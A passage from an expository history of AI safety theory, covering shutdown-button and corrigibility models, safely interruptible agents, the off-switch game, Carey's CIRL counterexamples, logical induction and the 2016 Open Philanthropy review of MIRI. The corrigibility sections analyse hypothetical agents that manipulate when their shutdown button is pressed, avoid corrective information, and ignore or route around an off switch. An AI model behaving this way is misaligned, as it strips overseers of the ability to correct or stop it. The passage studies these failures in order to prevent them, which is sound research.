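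This failure seems hard to repair because it comes from a conflict between the fourth and fifth conditions. An agent that acts exactly like a maximiser of U_N until someone presses the button has to save the 0.01. If it instead gives up the 0.01 to preserve the shutdown mechanism, the designers must decide how much it should be willing to give up. They cannot tell it to preserve the mechanism above all else, since it might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoided this failure but still made agents act as if they had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

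Their version has a similar problem. The value of a first action is E[U_N | no press; a₁], so the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Even if the water program assigns a 90 per cent probability to a shutdown, it has no incentive to leave the valves in a state that the engineers could manage by hand.

The agent may also arrange for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose its normal utility U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. After tails, the arm presses the button and f compensates the agent with the 10 it would have received for heads. The agent builds the arm because it then receives 10 however the coin lands.

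Armstrong had recommended attaching the correction to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. An arm that monitors a coin differs from such a measurement, as do programmers who press a button because of what they see. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that the programmers shut it down in those cases. If the programmers tend to press the button after what the agent considers good news, the agent has an incentive to change that tendency. So the correction also fails the second and third conditions, although it gives the agent no incentive to change the probability alone.

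Soares and colleagues thought this second failure might be fixable. It resembles a standard objection to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. They suggested that an agent might avoid the problem by considering what would result from the button not being pressed, instead of what that would indicate. Armstrong later found a use for the same behaviour. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call it "effective disbelief" and list it as one of three separate goals that indifference methods can serve. The other two are making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence it, and changing smoothly from one reward function to another.

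All these results also assume that somebody has written U_S, but it is unclear what an agent halfway through constructing a building should do when told to shut down. Stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building would keep parts of the agent running for days. "Corrigibility" suggested that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would meet all five conditions and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

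### Agents that learn from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addressed a more limited question about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The question was how to keep an agent from learning to avoid interruptions after people interrupt it. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) described this as the part of corrigibility that is visible from within machine learning.

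In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 per step for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, but it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets a reward of 0. The robot now averages at most 0.5 per step outside, so it learns to stay inside and sort boxes.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choices, and not as an event in its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it comes to behave as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it learns. Many learning agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target made up of the reward r just received and the value of the next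 state s′, reduced by a discount factor γ:

Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

If a person forces the robot to stop outside, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate of the value of going outside, so the estimate falls. Q-learning uses the best available action, so the interruption does not lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its target, which then uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

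The proofs assume that the reward function is correct, that there are finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that people always stopped at the door would never learn the value of carrying boxes. Interruptions must therefore sometimes fail, although their chance of success can rise towards 1. They are least reliable early in training, when a robot is most likely to need them. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a program could simulate. They left open how to handle methods that search directly for good policies, and how to handle interruptions at a known time, such as 2 a.m. every night, for which the agent ought to prepare.

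This work differs most from the 2015 paper in assuming that the reward function is correct. In the 2015 paper, the button exists because U_N may be wrong. The theorems also concern habits an agent picks up from being interrupted, but an agent that can read about its button and plan ahead might disable it before anyone presses it. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) makes the related criticism that the approach works only if the states the agent considers leave out the agent itself and the shutdown signals.

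### Uncertainty about what people want

A designer might make the agent uncertain of its own goals instead of indifferent to the shutdown button. The agent could then treat correction as information about those goals, which would give it a reason to accept correction. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) showed that such an agent may still prefer not to receive this information.

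His agent gives equal probability to two theories of value, one on which only cakes have value and one on which only deaths do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It may first ask its programmer which theory is right, and it already knows that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and value it at 1. It chooses not to ask, because it can then cause three deaths and value each at one half, for a total of 1.5.

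Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action change the probability the agent expects to give to each theory. This agent knows the answer will be cake, so it would have to believe in cake already. The requirement must also hold conditional on every fact. Otherwise, the agent could avoid learning that "the right theory is whichever one is harder to satisfy", from which it can infer nothing about cake or death until it finds out which is harder.

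*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described a case in which uncertainty makes an agent accept shutdown. A robot can take an action worth U to a human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to maximise U, but it is unsure what U is, while the human knows.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

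- If it acts at once, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits, a rational human allows the action only when it is good, so the robot expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot therefore has a positive reason to keep its off switch working, which indifference never provides. This reason disappears if the robot regards the human's decision as random, since the decision then carries no information about U.

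People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This falls to 2 when e is 0.4, and if the human errs more than 40 per cent of the time, the robot does better to bypass the switch. This threshold equals the robot's own 40 per cent chance of being wrong. The same rule holds for any action worth +10 or −10 that the robot thinks is more likely good than bad. The robot defers only if the human is less likely to err than the action is to be harmful. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its action will defer only to a human who errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

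Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where π′ measures how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A robot that is more uncertain has more to gain from a human who responds to U. They did not think a robot should always defer: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Nor can designers simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends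 on only five statistics.

The result depends on the robot already aiming at the human's utility and having accurate beliefs about it. Hudson points out that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. In the model, the human's choice is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide for itself whether to act.

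### Carey's counterexamples

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), by Ryan Carey with support from MIRI, examines what happens if the programmers make a mistake in the robot's model of human values. In the paper's basic game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

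A robot with the error values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. In 5 per cent of all cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1, so the human's payoff is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The remaining cases can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human's average payoff is negative under any strategy.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but it concludes that it should continue under both values of θ. The mistake is in the formula, which the robot treats as certain. The agent that drugs people to satisfy them has the same weakness.

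Carey then hard-coded the robot to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the switch works. But if the robot can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where the human can use the switch, the faulty robot does so, and the expected value is negative again.

Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes every robot shut down, faulty or not, so the human gains nothing. A simple form of utility indifference instead gives the robot whatever reward it expected when it reached the switch. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for instance because the robot can reuse the switch's parts. Keeping the robot exactly indifferent at every moment leaves its choice undefined. If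 it broke such ties by deferring to the human, it would have to defer whenever shutdown was possible, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

Carey considered a further safeguard, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and takes over only if its model has predicted the human's orders accurately. This safeguard can fail if a bug makes the robot treat two different actions as one. The robot could predict every order perfectly, then always perform the worse of the two actions once it takes over, so it would never shut down even if that was the better action.

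How large the losses are in these games depends on the numbers Carey chose, and a milder accident would leave the average positive. But the faulty robot would still ignore the command, and programmers want a shutdown button precisely for cases where the rest of the system has gone wrong. The earlier theorems do not cover such cases, because they require the robot's beliefs about human values to be correct.

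A shutdown button can work only if some part of the system works. Carey wanted that part to be a small, simple module whose code engineers could verify. Even if the robot's reward function, beliefs and list of possible actions were all mistaken, the module would override the robot's actions on command, and the robot would have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it and some small incentive to keep it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a robot in the same framework, but did not do so.

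## Logical induction, 2016

Logical induction gets sensible frequencies and respect for logical relations from a single requirement about betting. This is a weaker version of the requirement in an argument for the laws of probability that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. They should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the argument concludes that a rational person's probabilities never allow one.

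This standard is too strict for mathematics. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other person doesn't, such as the 87,653rd digit of π.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore restricts the bookmaker to bets generated by a polynomial-time program. The bookmaker succeeds only if it can win without limit while risking a limited amount. A reasoner can lose bets on a thousand digits of π and still meet this standard, but it fails if such a program can find a pattern in its mistakes and profit from it forever.

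### Markets, worlds and traders

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share of a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Its price on day n is Pₙ(φ), and a price of 0.75 means that the reasoner currently gives φ a probability of 75 per cent. A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on.

A deductive process is a program that produces growing finite sets of proved sentences D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

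*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that in the simplest market, which would pay out on a sentence when a proof of it appears, prices would be probabilities of being provable. If Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes φ, neither φ nor its negation would ever pay out, so their prices should add up to 0 instead of 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead value shares in every world that the deductive process has not yet excluded. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It must follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and make every sentence in Dₙ true, but it may contradict arithmetic in ways that only a longer proof would reveal. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, and someone buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least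 one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a function of all prices through day n. The function must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price changes the number of shares traded only slightly. A trader is efficient if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader doesn't need any information about whether the sentences it trades are true. For example, one simple trader compares the prices of φ and not-not-φ, buys the one with the lower price and sells the other.

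Let Tᵢ be everything the trader gains and gives up on day i, including cash, and let W(Tᵢ) be its value in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W consistent with Dₙ,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. If a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, for example, a trader can buy one share every day. It risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day with no further risk.

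A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficient trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

### Profiting from an unproved pattern

Suppose the water program's new planner contains a routine that outputs a pump setting of 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no single proof covers all inputs. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the routine outputs 0, 1 or 2". A program can write φₙ down quickly, but the only way to prove it is to run the routine. Suppose running it takes so long that the proof of φₙ appears on day 2ⁿ, and that the market prices φₙ at 60 cents on day n.

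A trader can buy one share of φₙ on day n, wait for the proof, and then buy a share of whichever sentence is current:

| Day of purchase | Sentence | Day of proof | Total profit after proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ₁ | 2 | $0.40 |
| 2 | φ₂ | 4 | $0.80 |
| 4 | φ₄ | 16 | $1.20 |
| 16 | φ₁₆ | 65,536 | $1.60 |

The trader never holds more than one unproved share, so it can never be more than 60 cents down. Its profit has no upper limit, so it exploits the market. (To be efficient, it has to check for proofs with limited time each day, so it may notice them late. To be continuous, it can buy nothing at 90 cents or above, a full share at 80 cents or below, and a fraction in between.)

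A logical inductor therefore cannot keep pricing these sentences at 60 cents. If the price of φₙ on day n were 80 cents or less infinitely often, this trader would gain at least 20 cents infinitely often. The same argument works for any price below $1, so Pₙ(φₙ) must approach 1. For large n, the market assigns φₙ a probability near 1 by day n, although the proof will not arrive until day 2ⁿ.

A trader that bets on a false pattern, such as "the routine always outputs 0", loses money. The market works without advance information about which patterns are real.

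### Setting the prices

The definition would be of little interest if no market satisfied it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable one exists for every deductive process, by giving an algorithm with four steps:

1. *List the traders.* The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program outputs a valid strategy for day n within the limit, the algorithm uses that strategy. Otherwise the trader does nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.
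2. *Cap their budgets.* For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy that can lose at most b dollars. It scales down any trade that could take the copy below −b in a world consistent with Dₙ. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.
3. *Combine them.* On day n, the first n traders take part. The algorithm multiplies the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds everything up into one large trader, the trading firm. The copies can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b), which is $2. If one of them could win without limit, so could the firm, because the losses of the others could never cancel more than $2 of its winnings.
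4. *Choose the prices.* The algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's trade on day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The firm's gains over all days then add up to less than $1, so it does not exploit the market. By step 3, no efficient trader does.

The last step requires a proof that such prices exist, since the firm's orders depend on the prices and the prices have to depend on the orders. Take any list of prices and add to each one the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtract the number it would sell. Then replace any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At these prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for a full dollar, or sells it for nothing, and none of these can make a profit. For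 example, if the firm's order for φ at price p is 3 × (0.7 − p) shares, the fixed point is 0.7. The algorithm tries lists of rational prices in turn until it finds one close enough to a fixed point.

Without continuity, a self-referential sentence would break the method. Let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". A trader that bought χ below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must have a price in between at which it does neither. Defensive forecasting, an earlier method from statistics, also uses continuity to find predictions that a gambler cannot beat.

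The construction also shows how a profitable trader moves the price. If only the trader from the table is interested in φₙ, the firm keeps buying below 90 cents, so the fixed point is at 90 cents or higher. Other traders may hold the price down by selling, but they lose 40 cents on each share sold at 60, and their budgets eventually run out, though this can take a very long time. If the trader is number 1,000 on the list and needs a budget of $1, its weight is 2^(−1001). The firm gains less than $1, and the other copies lose at most $2, so the bounds in the proof allow this trader about 10^302 profitable purchases before the price has to rise.

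### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, which are two of these properties, and proved that ten others follow. Each proof describes a trader that would exploit any market without the property.

For every sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) converges to a limit P∞(φ) as n grows. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

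*The limits are coherent.* P∞ gives every theorem probability 1 and obeys the addition rule for sentences that cannot both be true. If φ is not provable, P∞(φ) is below 1, and if φ is not refutable, P∞(φ) is above 0. To see why it stays above 0, suppose the price of an irrefutable sentence fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. The number of shares it held would grow without limit, with each share worth $1 in some remaining world.

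These limiting prices fail Gaifman's condition, as do any coherent limits that a program can approach. The condition requires certainty about a general law whenever every instance is certain. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" approaches a number below 1, because Peano arithmetic does not prove it.

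*Provable patterns raise prices before the proofs arrive.* If a program can list theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on in polynomial time, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1,

however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced striking formulas, often without proof. After checking enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

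*Prices of related sentences are consistent.* Suppose a program lists groups of sentences, and it is provable that exactly one sentence in each group is true. Then the prices in the nth group add up to nearly 1 on day n. If exactly three of seven are true, the seven prices add up to nearly 3, even when nothing yet indicates which three. This property includes all the conditions of inductive coherence, the earlier standard for respecting logical relations.

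*Unpredictable sentences are priced by how often they are true.* Suppose a proportion p of the sentences φₙ are true, and no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion. Then the price Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. If the digits of π at certain enormous positions are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents. The Benford algorithm did this too, but it could not keep the probabilities of related sentences consistent.

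*Prices are calibrated.* Consider a sequence of sentences that the theory can prove or disprove, and the days n on which the price of φₙ is between 0.79 and 0.81. If there are infinitely many such days and the proportion of true sentences among them converges, its limit is between 0.79 and 0.81. (The formal version gives only partial weight to prices near the edges of the range.) The proportion does not always converge. Suppose that a billion sentences in a row are all equivalent to "a certain distant digit of π is even". A price of 0.5 is right for each of them, but once the digit is known, all billion errors will be in the same direction. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the average error approaches zero on any subsequence sparse enough that the market receives the earlier answers before it must price the next sentence.

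A logical inductor can also predict observations if its language contains symbols that the axioms leave undefined. P∞ then gives any sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it. A modified version of Demski's random theories had seemed to fall short on this kind of prediction.

### Prices of sentences about prices

Since the market is a program, sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices. Let φₙ again come from an efficient list. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b by a small margin, which may shrink to 0 as n grows, then

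Pₙ("Pₙ(φₙ) is between a and b") → 1.

If Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range by such a margin, the probability assigned to the same sentence approaches 0. The 2013 reflection principle provided exact certainty about such ranges, but its proof gave no way to compute the probabilities. A logical inductor is computable, but its errors about its own probabilities only shrink towards zero.

Self-referential sentences do not upset this. Let χₙ be equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Then

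Pₙ(χₙ) → 0.8.

If the price were clearly below 80 cents, χₙ would be true, so traders would buy χₙ. If the price were clearly above 80 cents, χₙ would be false, so they would sell. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from predicting which side it will fall on.

### Trust in later beliefs

The prices on a later day m reflect more proofs and more traders. Here m may be any reasonably computable function of n that is always larger than n, such as 2ⁿ. Let Eₙ be the expected value of a quantity according to the prices on day n. The first result is that

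Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)] → 0.

A logical inductor's current price for a sentence is close to the price it expects to assign later. If it expected the price of φₙ to rise from 30 cents to 70, it would already have raised the price.

The second result concerns what happens if the later price turns out to be high. Roughly,

Eₙ[φₙ, given that Pₘ(φₙ) > p] ≳ p,

where φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. Suppose that a sentence costs 20 cents today. If the market were told that the price would later be above 95 cents, today's price would become at least about 95 cents.

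The exact theorem replaces the condition "Pₘ(φₙ) > p" with a number I that is 0 when the later price is at most p, 1 when it is at least slightly higher than p, and in between when the later price is in between:

Eₙ[φₙ × I] ≳ p × Eₙ[I].

The blurred threshold is necessary. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day m is below 50 cents". If the price on day m is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so today's market should price φₙ near zero conditional on that event. Trust with a sharp threshold would instead require a conditional price of at least 50 cents.

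For the water program, this partly replaces the step from "b is provably safe" to "b is safe", which Löb's theorem blocks. A logical inductor can rely on its later prices for sentences it has not proved, even those to which it now assigns a low probability. It does not need to predict which sentences' prices will rise, which fits the Vingean principle.

The theorem is compatible with Löb's theorem because its guarantee is approximate and describes how prices behave along a list of sentences. The deductive process does not have to prove that high prices are always right, or even that its own theory is consistent. Armstrong had already observed that Löb's argument fails once each step of self-reference loses a little precision, and logical induction provides a computable system in which this kind of trust holds.

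The theorem is still weaker than what a parent agent needs. The later beliefs belong to the same market after more computation, so the theorem doesn't cover a successor that reasons in some other way. It also guarantees little about events that the market considers very improbable. If Eₙ[I] approaches zero, both sides of the inequality do too, and it holds whatever the market would conclude in those cases. A rare but dangerous mistake could therefore be consistent with the theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues thought the subject subtle enough to deserve a separate paper.

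### Slow, late and without a purpose

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use and described its running time as "abysmal". The algorithm finds its prices by trial and error. To check one list of prices for 300 sentences directly, it would have to calculate the firm's gain in 2^300 worlds, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A faster computer would not solve the second problem, which is that nobody can calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin ε, and name a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. That program could decide which sentences are theorems:

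1. Search for a proof of φ. If one appears, φ is a theorem.
2. Meanwhile, for smaller and smaller margins ε, check the prices after the named day. If one of them is at or below 1 − ε, φ is not a theorem.

One of the searches must succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem approaches a limit below 1. But no program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem, so no such waiting time is computable. The result applies to every logical inductor, however efficient. It does not rule out useful convergence rates for restricted kinds of sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues left open how running time trades off against speed of convergence.

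A logical inductor's early prices can also be almost anything, because changing its prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. For example, every price could be zero for the first billion days. An operator therefore can't tell from the criterion alone whether to trust today's price for "this valve is safe". This is the most serious limitation for safety, since a successor has to be trustworthy on the day it takes over the pumps.

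Garrabrant and colleagues defended the work by comparing it to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run but which resembles practical methods that combine many predictors, reward accuracy and penalise complexity. They proposed testing whether a limited set of fast traders in a narrow field, with prices found by standard approximation methods, would produce results that respected logical patterns. The comparison is a fair reason to study an ideal method, but it does not show that a practical version would keep the guarantees.

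Later presentations are more accessible. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account of the criterion and its main consequences. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and restates the algorithm as a short recursion that keeps an account for each trader. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, introduces logical induction after discussing FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove within a fixed budget that the other will cooperate. FairBot treats everything it cannot prove within that budget alike, whereas a logical inductor can give one unproved statement a higher price than another.

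The algorithm has no goals and makes no decisions, even about its own reasoning. A user who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture cannot make it concentrate on relevant sentences. The theorems also don't guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a certain unexpected kind. Now that the theorem has been proved, its falsehood can be shown to imply anything, including 1 = 2. A logical inductor might give reasonable conditional probabilities before the proof is found, but no theorem guarantees this. The same difficulty arises for an agent that compares its options. If its program is deterministic, "the program takes action b" is a false mathematical statement for every action except the one it will take.

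## The external review of 2016 and the dispute that followed

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a funder that had made the risks of advanced AI one of its focus areas, reviewed MIRI's theoretical research to decide how much money to give it. Garrabrant and his co-authors had not yet written up logical induction. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia and its papers rarely fitted a single subfield, so Open Philanthropy knew of few people clearly qualified to judge them.

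MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's implementation of model polymorphism in the proof assistant HOL. The other four concerned logical uncertainty: the paper on inductive coherence, a paper on learning from feedback that can arrive arbitrarily late, an unpublished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on approximation algorithms, and logical induction.

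Four technical advisors took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the first four items, and the funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. None of these eight saw logical induction, because MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's program officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it instead. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research would make AI safer.

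### What the reviewers found

The funder concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that this research had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other work it might fund. It called the judgement about potential "particularly tentative". Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisors, the funder compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would produce substantially more.

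The HOL paper was the main exception. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar didn't seem to have built a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which a self-updating program would need.

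The paper on inductive coherence received less favorable reviews. One outside reviewer saw no reason why its conditions were the right ones, and suspected that no program could tell how close an early probability was to its final value. Logical inductors turned out to have a similar limitation. One of the advisors objected that an inductively coherent program could be certain of something false today, as long as it eventually corrected itself. A program that missed many patterns might be safe if it was suitably unsure. This advisor preferred research such as double Q-learning, which corrects Q-learning's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is.

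The advisors also doubted that the problems mattered much in practice. One reviewer of the HOL paper expected that real agents would use rules of thumb, with logic as an occasional tool, and so would not run into the Löbian obstacle. The other thought an agent could probably trust itself based on the kind of evidence people use to judge their own reliability, but added that the question was not "open-and-shut".

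There was a strong consensus among the advisors that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that deep learning has since become the usual way to train advanced AI and that MIRI has moved away from the research the advisors reviewed.

These verdicts cover only part of MIRI's work. *MIRI update and fundraising case* divides alignment research into making systems highly reliable, better approximating human values in them, and reducing the risks from systems that fall short in either respect. All five items concerned reliability rather than corrigibility, which belongs in the third category. The funder had also asked for work by newer staff, partly because older papers might include collaborations with Christiano. The review therefore covers little of the work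 on shutdown models or the early work on tiling, and the reviewers judged what became MIRI's best-known result from a presentation.

MIRI's staff later complained that the funder had left out the one paper they had written for academic readers. A critic replied that MIRI had made a surprising mistake by submitting technically modest papers to a review partly about technical quality.

### The grant of $500,000

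Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Because of its doubts about the research, it recommended a single grant of $500,000, when MIRI's budget was about $2 million a year.

The funder had several reasons for making any grant. MIRI had studied the problem for years while few others did, and Christiano, who had thought about it longest of the four advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The funder also wanted more technical people working on AI risk and a wider variety of approaches. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values in depth as early as 2001, and with inspiring other useful researchers. Some of MIRI's staff had just begun research on machine learning, which the funder thought might prove more valuable. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior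 staff for the time they had spent on the review.

The funder also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject. It expected to renew the grant after a year, but said that after two years it would probably need a stronger case for the theoretical research, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit.

### MIRI's defence of its methods

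MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with many of the criticisms. He thought neither the paper on inductive coherence nor the one on delayed feedback was compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in how hard the two papers' methods were to combine, because attempts to combine them had led to logical induction.

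One advisor had suggested two easier ways around the Löbian obstacle: give an agent enough axioms to trust some large but finite number of successors, or let it improve separate modules as long as each kept certain weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and found it did not help. Trusting a finite number of successors would help in a sense, but nobody at MIRI planned to run an agent that only proves theorems. MIRI studied the obstacle because it showed that the best existing models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference.

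He also argued that heuristics would not avoid the problem, because a heuristic that approximates a failing method will probably fail too. This argument is good only if practical heuristics do approximate such a method. Soares observed that people more or less trust themselves most of the time, and they do so without any theory of self-reference.

He thought most of the disagreement was about two questions. One was how hard it would be to align an AI smarter than people without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and he was more pessimistic about this than the advisors. The other was whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first, and he was more optimistic than they were about that. Expert reviews of individual papers could not settle either question.

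Yudkowsky questioned the standard of judgement itself in an email that he wrote before the reviews and that Soares attached to his reply. He argued that progress at this stage consists mainly of becoming clearer about the problems. He said that Armstrong's first proposal for utility indifference "completely failed to work", but that it moved people beyond joking that holding an AI's off switch might be dangerous and gave them an open problem to solve. He thought a difficult proof was often a sign that researchers were still confused, and he expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to look so simple that reviewers would think they could have had them too.

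This is a reasonable account of how a new field might develop, but it helps a funder very little, because an idea that looks obvious may in fact be obvious. It also fits the sample badly, since Yudkowsky's example came from research on corrigibility, which the reviewers were not asked about.

### Dewey's estimate of 10 per cent

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. It concerned "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for research that seeks complete, principled descriptions of how an agent should reason and decide. He had found it hard to get a crisp statement of the case for this research, and settled on the following version:

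1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
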